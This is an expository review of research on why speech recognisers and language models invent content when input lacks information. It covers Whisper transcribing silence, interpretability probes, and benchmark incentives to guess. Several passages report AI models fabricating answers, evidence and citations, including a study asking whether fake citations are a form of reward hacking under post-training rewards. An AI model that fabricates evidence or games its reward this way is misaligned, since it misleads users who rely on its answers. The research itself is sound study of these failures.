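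*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) points out that Whisper has no separate speech detector. The decoder that writes the text also provides the evidence for whether there is any speech to transcribe. If the recording contains no words, the decoder can still assign a high probability to a fluent sentence.

Another type of speech recogniser, known as CTC, assigns each short slice of sound a piece of text or a "blank", so it can represent silence directly. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, ran a CTC model and Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC model for 13.52%. The two models also had different training data, but the size of the gap suggests that a decoder that generates text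 freely is a large part of the problem.

### Words from recordings without speech

The best-known study of text invented by Whisper used recordings of real speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Koenecke and colleagues (2024) transcribed more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, such as descriptions of violence. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

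When a recording contains speech, it is hard to tell whether a model invented words or misheard them. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* by testing Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. Most were everyday sounds from public collections, from which the researchers removed music and anything labelled as containing voices. They added about 9,300 files of silence and artificial noise. The correct transcript for every recording was empty, but Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

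Much of this text consisted of stock phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. Others included "so", "oh my god" and "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a volunteer subtitling site. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to the video subtitles in Whisper's training data. Like the letter S that Gosselin and Schyns recovered from noise, these phrases reflect the system's prior expectations.

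Not every output was a stock phrase, though. Of the 41,231 different transcripts, all but 1,270 occurred only once. A few were reasonable, such as "meow" for the sound of a cat.

#### Length

For a second experiment, Barański and colleagues took 200 of the recordings and cut or repeated them to fixed lengths.

| Length of clip | Clips that produced text | Share of that text among the 30 most common phrases |
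|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

None of these clips contained any speech, so their signal about what someone said was zero at every length. Even so, the rate at 30 seconds was more than five times the rate at 10. The same recording also tended to produce different text at different lengths, so its sound alone didn't determine the words. (Before the researchers changed their lengths, these 200 recordings produced text 70.5% of the time, so they were not typical of the full collection.)

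People in a Ganzfeld take minutes to start hallucinating, whereas Whisper often invented words for a one-second clip. The increase between 10-second and 30-second clips looks a little more like a build-up, but Whisper processes the whole window at once, so the effect doesn't develop over time.

Length also mattered when there was real speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper could transcribe correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9% with 10 seconds and 44.5% with 30. They counted only repeated text and phrases from their list, so they would have missed other fabrications. The speech was just as clear as before, so a recording can contain plenty of signal and still lead to fabrication in the parts that have none. This fits the finding about speakers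 with long pauses. However, many of the longer recordings no longer fitted into one window, and the researchers suspect that the way Whisper handles several windows contributed to the hallucinations.

#### Silence, noise and music

When the researchers in the same experiment replaced the added sounds with silence, they detected hallucinations in 17.1% of transcripts, compared with 21.1% for the sounds. The difference is small but in the direction that the Charles Bonnet research predicts. The content of the hallucinations differed more. Silence mostly led to stock phrases, while the sounds mostly led to repeated text.

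Zolkepli compared types of sound more directly in September 2026. His quiet recordings contained only "room tone", the faint background noise of an empty room. The table shows results for Whisper large-v3 and for a version that other developers adapted to Malay using training data that included sounds without speech.

| Sound | Clips | Large-v3 wrote words | Large-v3 wrote anything | Malay version wrote words |
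|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 61.9% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% | 31.0% |
| Other sounds without speech | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% | 9.3% |

Large-v3 wrote words less often for room tone than for the two richer sounds. With only 42 clips, the true rate for room tone could be from about 47% to 75%, but even the top of that range is well below the rates for the other two. This agrees with the prediction that noisy input causes more fabrication than nearly empty input.

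Another possible explanation is that Whisper learned to expect words when it hears music, because music in online videos often accompanies singing or speech. The Malay version wrote words less often for other sounds than for room tone, which suggests that which sounds most often produce words depends on training. Barański and colleagues found little difference between broad types of sound, with rates from 31% for background noise to 49% for sounds whose source is unclear.

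#### Why the published rates disagree

For large-v3 alone, these studies report rates from 40.3% to 100%, partly because they count different things. Zolkepli's 100% includes transcripts that consist of a single full stop, which contain no invented speech. Barański and colleagues counted only transcripts with at least one letter or number. Wang and colleagues counted any text at all, and for more than half of their clips the text was just "so". Only 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens. A user would easily overlook a stray "so" but might believe a whole sentence.

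The no-speech threshold also matters. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala applied it at its default setting and still got text for 76.08% of the city sounds that Wang and colleagues used, and for 44.25% and 21.35% of the recordings in two other collections. The last figure may be a mistake, because their table gives the same number for a much smaller version of Whisper.

A recogniser can achieve a low rate by ignoring speech. Zolkepli also tested the models on recordings in which someone really says one of Whisper's stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching". The Malay version, which invented far fewer words than the others, transcribed only 41.1% of these phrases correctly, compared with 69.8% for the base model. It also left out the speech altogether in 58% of recordings of a repeated word or phrase. Such omissions are the audio equivalent of false abstention, and this model would have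 ranked first in a test that contained only silence and noise.

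## What happens inside the model when input is uninformative

Whisper can calculate a high probability that a recording contains no speech and still write a transcript, which the software then has to discard. A language model that describes a missing photo could be failing in a similar way, with internal activity that reflects the photo's absence but doesn't change the answer, or its activity may not reflect the absence at all. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to tell them apart.

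A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's **activation**. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

### Sparse autoencoders

A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that breaks activations down into such patterns, or features. It learns to approximate each activation as a weighted sum:

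activation ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed pattern, each f is zero or a positive number that gives the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. Training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalizes active features, so an autoencoder with thousands of them should use only a few at a time. To work out what a feature represents, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most. If these are all pictures of dogs, they call it a dog feature. This name is an interpretation, and the feature may also activate on inputs that have nothing to do with dogs.

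### Dogs and cheeseburgers from random noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study how transformers, the type of network behind language models, process input with little or no structure. They first gave 1.3 million images of random noise to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and trained an autoencoder on the activations from each of its twelve layers. They then gave CLIP 50,000 ordinary photographs and, for a random sample of the autoencoders' features, looked at the 16 photos that activated each feature most.

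The autoencoders had learned only from noise, but many of their features responded to recognisable things. Features in the early layers responded mostly to textures, such as mesh. Those in the sixth layer responded to furry dogs and cheeseburgers, and those in later layers to odometers, sharks and jack-o'-lanterns. Some features also affected how CLIP labelled pictures. When the researchers added one such feature's pattern to the activations for 32 unrelated photos, CLIP gave all 32 the feature's label.

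Suresh and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to impose meaning on input that has none. However, CLIP's dog feature may not be comparable to the dogs that people reported seeing in the Ganzflicker, because the features got their names from the photographs, not from the noise. CLIP had already learned to process pictures in terms of dogs and cheeseburgers, and noise passes through the same network. An autoencoder could therefore pick up a pattern that matters for dogs without CLIP having treated the noise as a dog.

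The researchers don't report running the same test on random patterns, which would be a useful control. With 50,000 photos to choose from, the top 16 for a random pattern might also have something in common. The researchers counted a feature as interpretable if the labels of its top photos had an average similarity of at least 0.75, but they don't give the average for unrelated labels, so it is hard to tell how strict that threshold was.

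Many of the features also depended on the autoencoder. Two sets of autoencoders trained with different random starting points and settings shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, 14% in layers five and six, and about 25% in deeper layers. Suresh and colleagues think the overlap is lowest in the middle layers because those layers explore more possibilities. Another explanation is that the features found there are less reliable.

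Gosselin and Schyns had stronger evidence that their observers found an S in noise, because the template came from the observers' own answers to the noise, whereas CLIP gave no answers about its noise images. CLIP can't confabulate or abstain in the usual sense, since it only scores how well pictures and captions match.

### More features for scrambled input

Next, Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary photos and text, then counted how many features were active when they scrambled the input. For text they used Pythia-160m, a very small language model, and shuffled pieces of various lengths. The effect was largest in the ninth of its twelve layers:

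| Length of the shuffled pieces | Average number of active features |
|---|---|
| Not shuffled | 67.6 |
| 30 words | 71.4 |
| 10 words | 80.2 |
| 6 words | 91.5 |
| 2 words | 130.4 |
| 1 word | 149.0 |

Shuffling single words activated 81 extra features, more than doubling the total. For pictures, the researchers shuffled square patches, and the smallest patches activated 38 extra features in the sixth layer of CLIP.

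The result for pictures is much weaker than it sounds. The number of active features rose by only 4%, from 966 to 1,004, and in seven of the other eleven layers it changed by less than one. This autoencoder was also not very sparse. It used 966 features to describe an activation of 768 numbers, although 768 suitable patterns can reproduce any such activation exactly. With so many features active at once, there is less reason to expect each one to mean something.

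The effect in text is large and grows steadily with the amount of shuffling. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model activates more concepts as it searches for structure that isn't there. However, the extra features might come from the autoencoder instead of the model. The autoencoder learned to describe activations from ordinary text, so it may need more features to describe the unfamiliar activations that shuffled text produces.

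The researchers could test this by training another autoencoder on shuffled text and applying it to ordinary text. If ordinary text then activated more features, the count would mainly measure how unfamiliar a text is to the autoencoder. Knowing how accurately the original autoencoders reconstructed the scrambled inputs would also help, but the paper gives accuracy only for ordinary ones.

Even if the extra features are real, they may not be a sign of confabulation. A model might also have more active features because it is keeping many interpretations open, which would be a reasonable response to a confusing text. Shuffled text also still carries some signal. A shuffled news report about a fire still contains the words "fire" and "smoke", though a reader can no longer tell who rescued whom.

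Suresh and colleagues used the number of features in CLIP's sixth layer to predict which photos the model would label wrongly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.65 for ordinary photos and 0.61 for shuffled ones, so the link between feature count and errors is weak. The errors also include forced guesses, because CLIP had to choose a label.

### Unfaithful summaries of ordinary articles

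For the last experiment, Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, summarise 1,006 articles. Another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). The researchers then tried to predict the scores from the features each article had activated in Gemma.

The best prediction used features from layer 11 and explained 27% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.27). It also correctly classified 73% of the scores as above or below the median. Features from layer 18 did not predict the scores.

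The researchers then picked the ten of 16,384 layer-11 features that contributed most to the prediction and set them to zero while Gemma processed the articles. The average score for the worst-scoring quarter of summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One summary had said that a review of care for older people in Wales would finish by the end of 2023, a date that wasn't in the article. With the ten features off, Gemma correctly described the review and gave no date.

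This is the most practical result in the paper, but it lacks two controls. The researchers don't report what happened when they turned off ten random features, or how the other three quarters of the summaries changed. They had selected the quarter they report on for its bad scores, which averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the worst, so the scores had far more room to fall than to rise. Almost any disturbance that led Gemma to write a different summary might have improved the average.

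The score also covers faults other than fabrication. In another example, about a teenager with cancer, the original summary said only that his story was a reminder to stay positive. It got a bad score for being vague and leaving out the illness.

The articles were complete, so Gemma's mistakes can't be a response to missing information. The features might instead reflect topics or styles that Gemma summarises poorly. When Suresh and colleagues tried the method on CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage, it scored only 0.54, where chance is 0.5. It scored 0.71 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

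The argument therefore has a gap. Noise contains patterns that CLIP uses for dogs, scrambled text activates extra features in Pythia, and features of intact articles predict bad summaries by Gemma. But nobody degraded Gemma's articles and checked whether extra features appeared and led to more fabrication. The researchers also say they don't yet know how the findings apply to the largest models. The idea from predictive coding that a system interprets poor input using what it has learned fits these results, but the results don't show that this interpretation ends up in the answer.

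### Uncertainty that may not reach the output

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) examines wrong answers that a model gives even though the right one is present in its activations. The paper's first version, *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, is more relevant to missing signal because it examined whether a model distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't, and whether the difference affects what it writes.

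In that version, Ruscio and Thompson compared activations for easy factual questions ("Who wrote *Frankenstein*?"), questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, and impossible ones. Some of the impossible questions had a false premise, such as one about George Washington's TikTok username. Others lacked context, such as "How much does it cost?" and "Who won the Super Bowl that year?"

The groups differed clearly on measures including intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which similar activations vary. In Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 11.8 for factual questions, 15.1 for hallucination-prone ones and 18.1 for impossible ones. Ruscio and Thompson say that uncertain inputs generally have two to three times the dimension of factual ones, but in their tables for language models the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.6. Like the extra features in scrambled text, these extra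 dimensions came with less informative input, but Ruscio and Thompson interpret them as a sign that the model has detected a problem.

They then argue that this detection hardly influences the output. To test this, they nudged activations slightly along the direction from the average factual activation to the average uncertain one. The next-token probabilities changed little, especially in late layers.

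However, their own control undermines this claim. Nudges in random directions had about the same effect as nudges along the uncertainty direction. In the late layers of Llama 3.2 3B, sensitivity was 5.85 along the uncertainty direction and 5.98 along a random one. A larger push changed the most likely token 66% of the time along the uncertainty direction, compared with 43% along a random one. So uncertainty still seems able to affect the output, but the model may not turn it into a refusal.

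Ruscio and Thompson also blame post-training for making models less sensitive to their own uncertainty. But their table of averages includes both the pretrained and chat versions of only one model, Llama 3.2 3B, and its chat version was five to nine times as sensitive as the pretrained one.

One experiment used a **probe**, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to force a refusal whenever it detected an uncertain question. The refusal rate on these questions rose from 0% to 100% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0% to 99.75% for Qwen 2.5 3B.

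Ruscio and Thompson report refusal rates only for the uncertain questions, so their results don't show whether the models still answered the factual ones. A program that refused everything would score equally well. The probe may also have learned to recognise the style of the questions, since "What is the capital of Poland?" is worded very differently from "How much does it cost?" A fairer test would always ask "How much does it cost?", after a sentence that states the price in half of the cases and something else in the other half. Only the available information would then differ.

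### Features for familiar names

Research on names has better evidence of cause and effect. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default, and they suspect that many hallucinations occur when a familiar name wrongly suppresses this refusal. For example, a model might recognise a name but not know the fact the user wants.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, describes related work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features in a small Google model that distinguish known from unknown people, films, songs and cities. Strengthening the "known" features led the model to make up answers about unfamiliar names instead of refusing, while strengthening the "unknown" features led it to refuse questions about familiar ones. Activity in the "unknown" features also weakened the part of the attention mechanism that looks up facts about a name.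 Because the researchers changed the features and saw the behaviour change, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the features affect whether the model answers.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this only in English, and the forum post extends it to other languages. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still works on that wrong answer. The features therefore seem to track whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has the right answer.

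This could explain some of the answers models fabricate when given useless documents. If a search returns passages about famous people, their names might suppress the model's refusal even though the passages don't contain the answer. An experimenter could test this by replacing the famous names with invented ones and checking whether the model abstains more often.

But familiar names can't explain every confabulation. Sethi and colleagues used made-up bank accounts and patients, which Gemini 2.5 Flash could not have recognised, and it still fabricated some answers. A question about the number plate in a missing photo may not contain a name. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) makes a useful distinction here.

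The paper separates uncertainty about an ambiguous input from gaps in the model's knowledge and from randomness in how the software picks tokens. The work on names is about gaps in knowledge, so it doesn't show whether a missing photo or an empty search result affects the same default refusal.

### Probes for mirages

Asadi and colleagues suggested that models that describe missing images may also ignore images they do receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, two open models that answer questions about pictures.

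You can't tell from an answer alone whether the model used the picture, so the researchers asked every question with and without it. They labelled the reply given with the picture "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the picture, the model said it couldn't answer. They left out unclear cases.

The researchers also had another model rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. Some questions produced a mirage in one wording and an admission that the picture was missing in another. The researchers trained the probes on such pairs, which made it harder for the probes to rely on a question's topic.

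Probes trained on the main stream of activations for these pairs were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the text did worse in every case, although on one set of medical questions the difference was just 68% versus 67%. So the activations probably contain a little information about mirages that the text doesn't.

Another type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the picture, was right up to 98% of the time. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the labels also came from comparing the replies with and without the picture. Nearly identical replies should have similar activations, while a reply that describes a lung and one that says there is no image should have very different ones. The probe may therefore be detecting how similar the replies are, which the researchers already knew.

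The probes also can't show what the model had detected before it answered, because Ben-Levi and colleagues recorded the activations after the reply was complete, with the reply included in the input. A mirage-like label can be wrong too, because a model may guess "pneumonia" without the X-ray and give the same answer when it does use the X-ray.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model works out the answer from the wording of the question. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their evidence is mainly that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of medical-scan questions whose text did not help Ovis find the right answer. They present this as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the activations. Nobody has yet shown that a false image forms, so the comparison with human hallucinations has no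 direct support here.

### Not noticing or not acting

A model's activations can contain information that later layers don't use. Even if a probe could perfectly detect from the activations that an input was uninformative, that wouldn't prove that the model used this information when producing its answer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can fail to use information that is in the prompt. The researchers gave small models a list such as "KEY1 = apple" and "KEY2 = banana", separated by filler text, and asked for the first value. When Qwen2.5-3B picked the wrong value with 256 tokens of filler, a probe of its internal activations could still recover the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens, the model got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the researchers repeated the correct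 pair near the question.

Knowledge from training can go unused as well. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* found that in 16% to 47% of hallucinations by chat models, the right answer had a substantial probability. The share was higher in larger models. In the later version of their paper, Ruscio and Thompson could often get a model to start with the right token by raising that token's score, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A model therefore can't always readily use the information that a probe can find.

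These studies concern answers that the model does have. When the signal is missing, the reply should instead reflect that there is no answer to find. The best evidence on this comes from the reasoning models described earlier. Liu and colleagues' classifiers could usually detect from a model's activity that a problem was unanswerable, even when the model went on to answer it. In Gu and colleagues' two models, by contrast, most failures to abstain probably came from written reasoning that never identified the gap.

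The two results are compatible. A model's activations may contain signs of a gap that its reasoning never mentions, and even when the reasoning does mention it, the answer may not change. *U-Space* (2026) offers a way to follow this process by identifying directions in a model's activations that correspond to words for doubt and certainty, then measuring each token's activations along them. This method might show whether doubt rises when a model reads an empty tool result and fades before it answers.

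In Miah and colleagues' image test, GPT-5.4 declined far more often when the prompt told it to classify the image first. It could evidently detect most of the unsuitable images, but by default it either didn't detect them or didn't act on what it detected.

When the gap in the input is obvious, as with a black rectangle or a question that makes no sense on its own, the failure looks more like detecting the gap but not acting on it. When the input looks plausible, as with another patient's X-ray or a maths problem with one number missing, the bigger problem is probably that the model doesn't detect the gap. This conclusion is tentative because most activation studies used small models, and none lowered the signal in steps while tracking both activations and fabrications.

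## Telling the possible causes apart

Suppose a user attaches a leaflet about a building and asks an assistant for the four-digit code to the front door. The leaflet doesn't give the code, and the assistant answers "1234". There are four main explanations for this:

1. The prior fills the gap. 1234 is a common code, so it is a likely continuation when nothing in the input points elsewhere.
2. Training and tests reward guessing. A guess might earn a point, while "I don't know" never does.
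3. Training never showed the model a case of missing evidence, so it never learned how to respond to one.
4. The question presupposes that the leaflet contains the code, and the model plays along.

More than one of these explanations can be true. The prior would explain why the assistant said "1234" and not "7306", while the others are about why it gave a code at all.

### The prior fills the gap

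If the prior supplies the answer, a model's made-up codes should match the ones it gives when asked the question without a leaflet. But the prior doesn't always supply the answer. In the search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, 65% of the wrong answers after irrelevant results copied a phrase from those results.

Priors can also cause errors when no information is missing. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions in which models had to choose between two similar scientists. Each question contained a short biography that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models often got these questions wrong even when they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts.

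Another test used 500 questions about everyday choices. A similar question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk", presumably because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a theorem in which the model produces whichever association was more common in training. But the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two candidates. In terms of Bayes' rule, this sets the likelihood ratio to 1 even though the prompt contains decisive evidence, so the prior decides the answer almost by assumption. The experiments show that models sometimes ignore decisive evidence, but not that they do so for this reason.

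A wrong answer that matches the model's prior isn't enough to show that missing signal caused the error. An experimenter also needs to know how often the model gives the same wrong answer when the document contains the right one.

### Rewards for guessing

#### Facts that appear once

The mathematical part of this explanation began with pretraining. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed that the training documents contain no errors and at most one such fact each, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assumed that, on average, unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

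hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. The last two terms are usually tiny.

Facts the model has seen exactly once can be used to estimate how much real text is about facts it has never seen. Similarly, if 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her future sightings will probably be of new species. A calibrated model has to produce statements about unseen facts as often as they appear in real text, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones.

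*Innovation* (2026), a reply to this theorem, distinguishes two results in it. The first is that a calibrated model must hallucinate if enough facts are missing from its training data. The second is that its hallucination rate is roughly the share of missing facts. The reply strengthens the first result and adds new lower bounds on the rate.

Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make things up about a text it has been given, because it could check each statement against the text. The theorem therefore explains why a pretrained model invents a stranger's birthday, but not why it invents a door code when it could check that the leaflet doesn't give one.

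#### Generating and classifying

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". They did this by linking generation to a classification test. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and the other half of randomly chosen falsehoods. To use a language model as the classifier, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. Then, for a model without prompts,

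rate of false output ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is the miscalibration at that threshold.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see for falsehoods that the model accepts. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, and the model accepts only those to which it gives a probability above 1/E. An accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the false output as to the classification errors.

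For valid statements that the model rejects, the argument relies on calibration. If much of the real text consists of statements to which the model assigns low probability, a calibrated model must give such statements the same total probability. Valid statements are few and can take up little of this probability, so most of it goes to falsehoods.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads to another bound, which again holds with a probability of at least 99%:

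rate of false output ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question no other example answers, and E is now the number of possible wrong answers to each question. Suppose s is 20% and the questions are about birthdays, so E is 364. With a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the paper, that follow-up experiments largely confirm the relationship.

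These bounds apply to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. Vempala said in a 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts this view with a 2024 proof by Xu and others that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could avoid hallucination entirely by using a database and a calculator for the questions they cover and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions, since Xu and others count any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer as a hallucination, which presumably includes "I don't know".

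Their theory also suggests that missing evidence should be fairly easy to handle. A model can learn the rule "If there is no photo, say so" from examples, much as it learns spelling, whereas it can't work out birthdays it hasn't seen, because they follow no pattern. If models break the rule, the cause is more likely to be a lack of examples or a reward for breaking it than a statistical necessity.

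#### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives post-training because of how benchmarks score answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give it partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

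p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t and rearranging gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms cancel, leaving p > t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. Even if one front door in ten used the code 1234, the assistant's guess would score −2.6 points on average under this rule, compared with +0.1 on an ordinary benchmark.

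In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They used 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the model's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing a point for each error. The other three models also had lower accuracy and higher average scores under that rule.

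A developer who chose methods by accuracy alone would therefore reject this one. That supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that such choices caused any existing model to hallucinate. The models also didn't fully adapt to the rule. When the stated penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

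Benchmarks may not be the only source of the incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can also reward guessing.

#### Made-up citations at each stage of training

If rewards cause fabrication, models should fabricate more once developers start training them with rewards. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested four versions of each of three open models: the pretrained model and three versions from successive stages of post-training. The 900 questions were about well-known works, obscure works or works that didn't exist. Naboulsi recorded how often a reply contained at least one made-up citation.

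On questions about obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for the pretrained models to 56.7% for the final ones. Most of the rise came in the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Averaged over the questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the pretrained level after this stage and 17 times that level after each of the next two.

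A model gets no reward for good answers while it imitates examples, so direct rewards can't explain most of the increase. The incentive might still have had an indirect effect if the people or models that wrote the examples tended to give confident, well-referenced replies.

The pretrained models' low rates are also misleading, because those models rarely cited anything. One cited a source in only 5.3% of its replies, compared with 76.3% for its final version. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on the obscure questions, where the incentive to guess is strongest, but it didn't. He concludes that rewards may play a role, but that proving this would require changing the reward during training.

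### No examples of missing evidence

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues develop the third explanation in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, using questions about images. They start by asking how much a model loses in training if it ignores the image. Their first proposition gives the answer:

loss of the best model that ignores images − loss of the best model that uses them = I(A; V | Q)

A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, and the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The right-hand side equals the signal defined in section four, so ignoring the image raises the loss by exactly the information about the answer that the image adds to the question.

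For ordinary cars with the colours assumed earlier, ignoring sharp photos would add 1.36 nats per question to a model's loss. If all the cars were New York taxis, 95% of them yellow and the rest one other colour, it would add only 0.20 nats. Training on such questions would do little to make a model use the photos. Asadi and colleagues similarly suggested that models might rely on what they already know because it is the shortest route to the right answer.

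How often this applies depends on the subject. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, images improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. In domains near the top of that range, a model that ignored the image would be much less accurate, so the first proposition can't explain why a model would describe missing images there.

The second proposition could, because it also applies to models that use images well. If every question in training comes with its proper image, nothing the model does without one affects the loss, so training never corrects it. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that are likely for the question:

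p(answer | question, no image) = average of p(answer | question, image) over likely images ≈ p(answer | question, likeliest image)

On this account, the model answers as if it had seen the most likely image, which for a medical scan may well be one that shows disease.

The two halves of the formula can give very different results. For the missing car, averaging gives "white" only 35% of the time, while using only the most likely image, a white car, gives it every time. The approximation works only if one kind of image is much more likely than the rest. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about the same missing scan 200 times, it gave many different diagnoses, which fits averaging better than a single imagined scan.

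Averaging over likely images gives the same answers as falling back on the prior, so the content of a mirage can't distinguish the first explanation from the third, but changing the training data can. Ahmed and colleagues found that mirages fell sharply when they trained models to decline questions with blank or wrong images, but not when they gave models general training in refusing questions. Both kinds of training teach a model to decline, so the difference suggests that the model needs to learn which inputs to decline.

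The third explanation also predicts that a model will handle the kinds of gap it has trained on better than other kinds. This fits GPT-5, whose training on missing content helped much more with missing charts than with the wider range of gaps in AbstentionBench. If a model kept fabricating after training on many examples of the same kind of gap, that would count against the explanation.

### Requests that presuppose evidence

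If the fourth explanation is right, models should fabricate more when a request presupposes more. For example, the question "What is the code to the front door?" implies that the answer is available, much as Orne and Scheibe's panic button implied that something strange would happen.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into requests with five levels of presupposition. For the false claim that vitamin C cures colds, the mildest request would be something like "Does vitamin C cure colds?" and the strongest something like "Write an article, citing studies, on how vitamin C cures colds."

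Models agreed with a claim more often when the presupposition was stronger, whether or not the claim was true. Models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level of presupposition. The researchers also read 240 replies that supported false claims and found invented evidence in about 12% of them, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

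This is good evidence that wording matters, but the strongest requests also change the task. Someone who asks for an article in favour of a claim may want a persuasive essay, and a model can write one without accepting the claim. The false claims also differ from missing evidence, because a model may well know that vitamin C doesn't cure colds, but it can't know an unpublished door code.

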